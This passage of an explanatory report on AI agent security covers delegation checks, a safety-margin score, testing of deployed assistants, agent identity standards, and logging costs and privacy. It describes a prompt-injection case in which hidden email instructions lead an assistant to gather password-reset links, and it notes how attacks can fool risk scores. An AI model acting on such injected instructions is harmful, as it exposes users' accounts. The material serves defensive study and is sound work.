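The caterer can then be fairly sure that someone signed in as the customer granted this authority, but not that she understood the screen she clicked through. If she changes her mind on Thursday, a caterer that checks only the signature and the expiry date will still accept the order on Friday morning. Short expiry times reduce this risk, as does checking with the issuer before each order, though that takes a little time.

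### Permitted but unwanted

Even if all of these checks work, an agent can do something its user allowed but didn't want. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of about 80 papers on agent security, calls this a mismatch between trust and authorisation. A permission stays the same even when something the agent has just read changes the reasons for trusting it.

One account divides an agent's work into belief, intention and permission. Suppose an assistant opens an email containing hidden instructions to collect password-reset links. It treats the instructions as the user's wishes (belief), plans to search the mailbox (intention), and already has the right to read email (permission). It would use the same permission to summarise meeting notes, so the mailbox provider has no reason to block the search.

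Shi, Du and colleagues propose weighing trust against risk before each action:

$$\text{SMR} = \frac{T_B \times T_I}{R_P}$$

The safety margin ratio (SMR) is $T_B \times T_I / R_P$, where $T_B$ is trust in the agent's information, $T_I$ is trust in its plan, and $R_P$ is the damage the action could do. The software lets the action run if the ratio is high, refuses if it is low, and asks the user if it is in between. As an invented example, suppose the cut-offs are 1 and 2. Reading an email at the user's request might score 0.9 × 0.8 / 0.3 = 2.4, so the software allows it. If the assistant has just opened a stranger's message, trust in its information might fall to 0.5. Reading another email would then score 1.3, so the software would ask the user. Forwarding a password-reset link, with a risk of 0.9, would score 0.44, so the software would refuse.

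The score's weak point is the source of its numbers. A good attack makes bad information look trustworthy, so the score could be high when a low score matters most. A cruder rule may be more practical. Once the assistant has read anything from outside the company, it would have to ask before sending anything out. But this rule still wouldn't help the students whose agent emailed a professor without showing them a preview, because they had asked for the email themselves and there was no attack.

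*SoK* also proves that no program can work out in advance, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever break its permissions. The proof uses the example of an agent that deletes files only if some other program eventually stops running, which no general method can predict. Limits can still be enforced without this prediction. If the mailbox provider blocks all deletions, nobody needs to predict whether the agent will attempt one. The proof is a good reason to enforce limits while an agent is running, but it doesn't justify giving up on testing.

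### Testing the product people use

Testing only the underlying model can give the wrong impression of the product. In Diep's audit, for example, models disclosed that they were AI much less often when the prompt gave them a profession. Testers therefore need access to the assistant that customers use, with the same hidden instructions, tools and permissions.

To test the email assistant, the tester could set up a mailbox of invented messages, some of which should contain hidden instructions. She could then give the assistant ordinary jobs, including vague ones such as "sort out Thursday". She should also ask for things the company says the assistant can't do. Afterwards, she should check the mailbox and the provider's log before reading the assistant's summary. She would need to repeat each job several times, because the results vary, and repeat the whole test after a major update.

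Running a product once misses much of what it can do. In the study by Pandey and colleagues, about half the skills appeared able to run system commands, but only one in twelve did so during its test session. Reading a skill's files and running it also turned up different problems. At least one method flagged 3,339 skills as risky, but both flagged only 978. Repeated scans gave the same verdict 84% of the time.

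Several kinds of organisation could do this work. A marketplace can scan every skill before anyone installs it. Pandey and colleagues suggest that a marketplace or an independent assessor could write and sign a profile of what a specific version of each skill can do. Large business customers can test an assistant in a dummy account before they buy it. Consumer organisations could buy a subscription and test the product without seeing its hidden instructions, because the product runs with them anyway. The Innovation Lab at Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organisation, already works with Stanford on a project called Loyal Agents, which includes South's work on delegation. An assessor paid by the provider would share some of the provider's incentives.

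### The state of the standards

NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The same month, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). Its questions were basic: what information an agent's identity should include, whether an identity should last for only one task, and how to issue and revoke an agent's keys.

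The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). One, from the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, described a gap between what people and agents expect of identity systems and what organisations have built. NIST has since published more advice, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) on 27 October. But NCCoE's web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, shows that the centre is still collecting views on the project's scope and has not yet drafted a project description. A company buying an assistant can't yet ask for one that meets a finished NIST guideline on agent identity.

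*AI Identity* (2026) reports that MCP added support for a newer version of OAuth to its web connections in January 2026. Google's A2A protocol, which connects agents to each other, has each agent publish a card with its name, skills and login requirements. The card is a self-description, like a tool's description, so other agents have the same reasons to check it.

A general permission to pay is not detailed enough for payments. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, can specify an amount and a recipient, which would suit the €300 catering order. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity, though in August NIST described this work as still in its early phases. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a November proposal, would bind an agent's credentials to hardware, which should make them much harder to steal than a key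 in a text file.

### Cost and privacy

Small developers may not be able to afford every check, but storing logs is cheap. If an assistant takes 50 actions a day and each log entry takes up a kilobyte, a working year of 250 days produces about 12.5 megabytes, roughly as much as a few photos. Reading the log and testing every update take far more effort. Marketplaces could at least start with the worst cases. In the MCP audit, 8% of servers accounted for 60% of the inaccurate tools. Pandey and colleagues found only 397 skills that could both read passwords or keys and send data out, few enough for people to review by hand. A small company can also cut its costs by giving its assistant fewer powers, because an assistant that can't send, delete or pay needs much less checking.

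The privacy objection is harder to answer, because a complete log of someone's email is a target for thieves and an employer could use it to monitor staff. The provider can store a fingerprint of each message instead of its text, but anyone can test guesses against an ordinary fingerprint, and a one-word reply is easy to guess. A fingerprint that also depends on a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The provider can also delete old entries, but that leaves less evidence if a dispute arises.

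Signed delegation could also reveal to every shop who is behind an agent. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a token that links an agent to a person's existing account without exposing their identity. This should work for a newspaper that only needs to know whether a reader has a subscription, but a caterer delivering lunch will need a name and address anyway. On the many sites where people now browse without logging in, a token that stays the same between visits would let the site recognise a returning visitor without learning her name.
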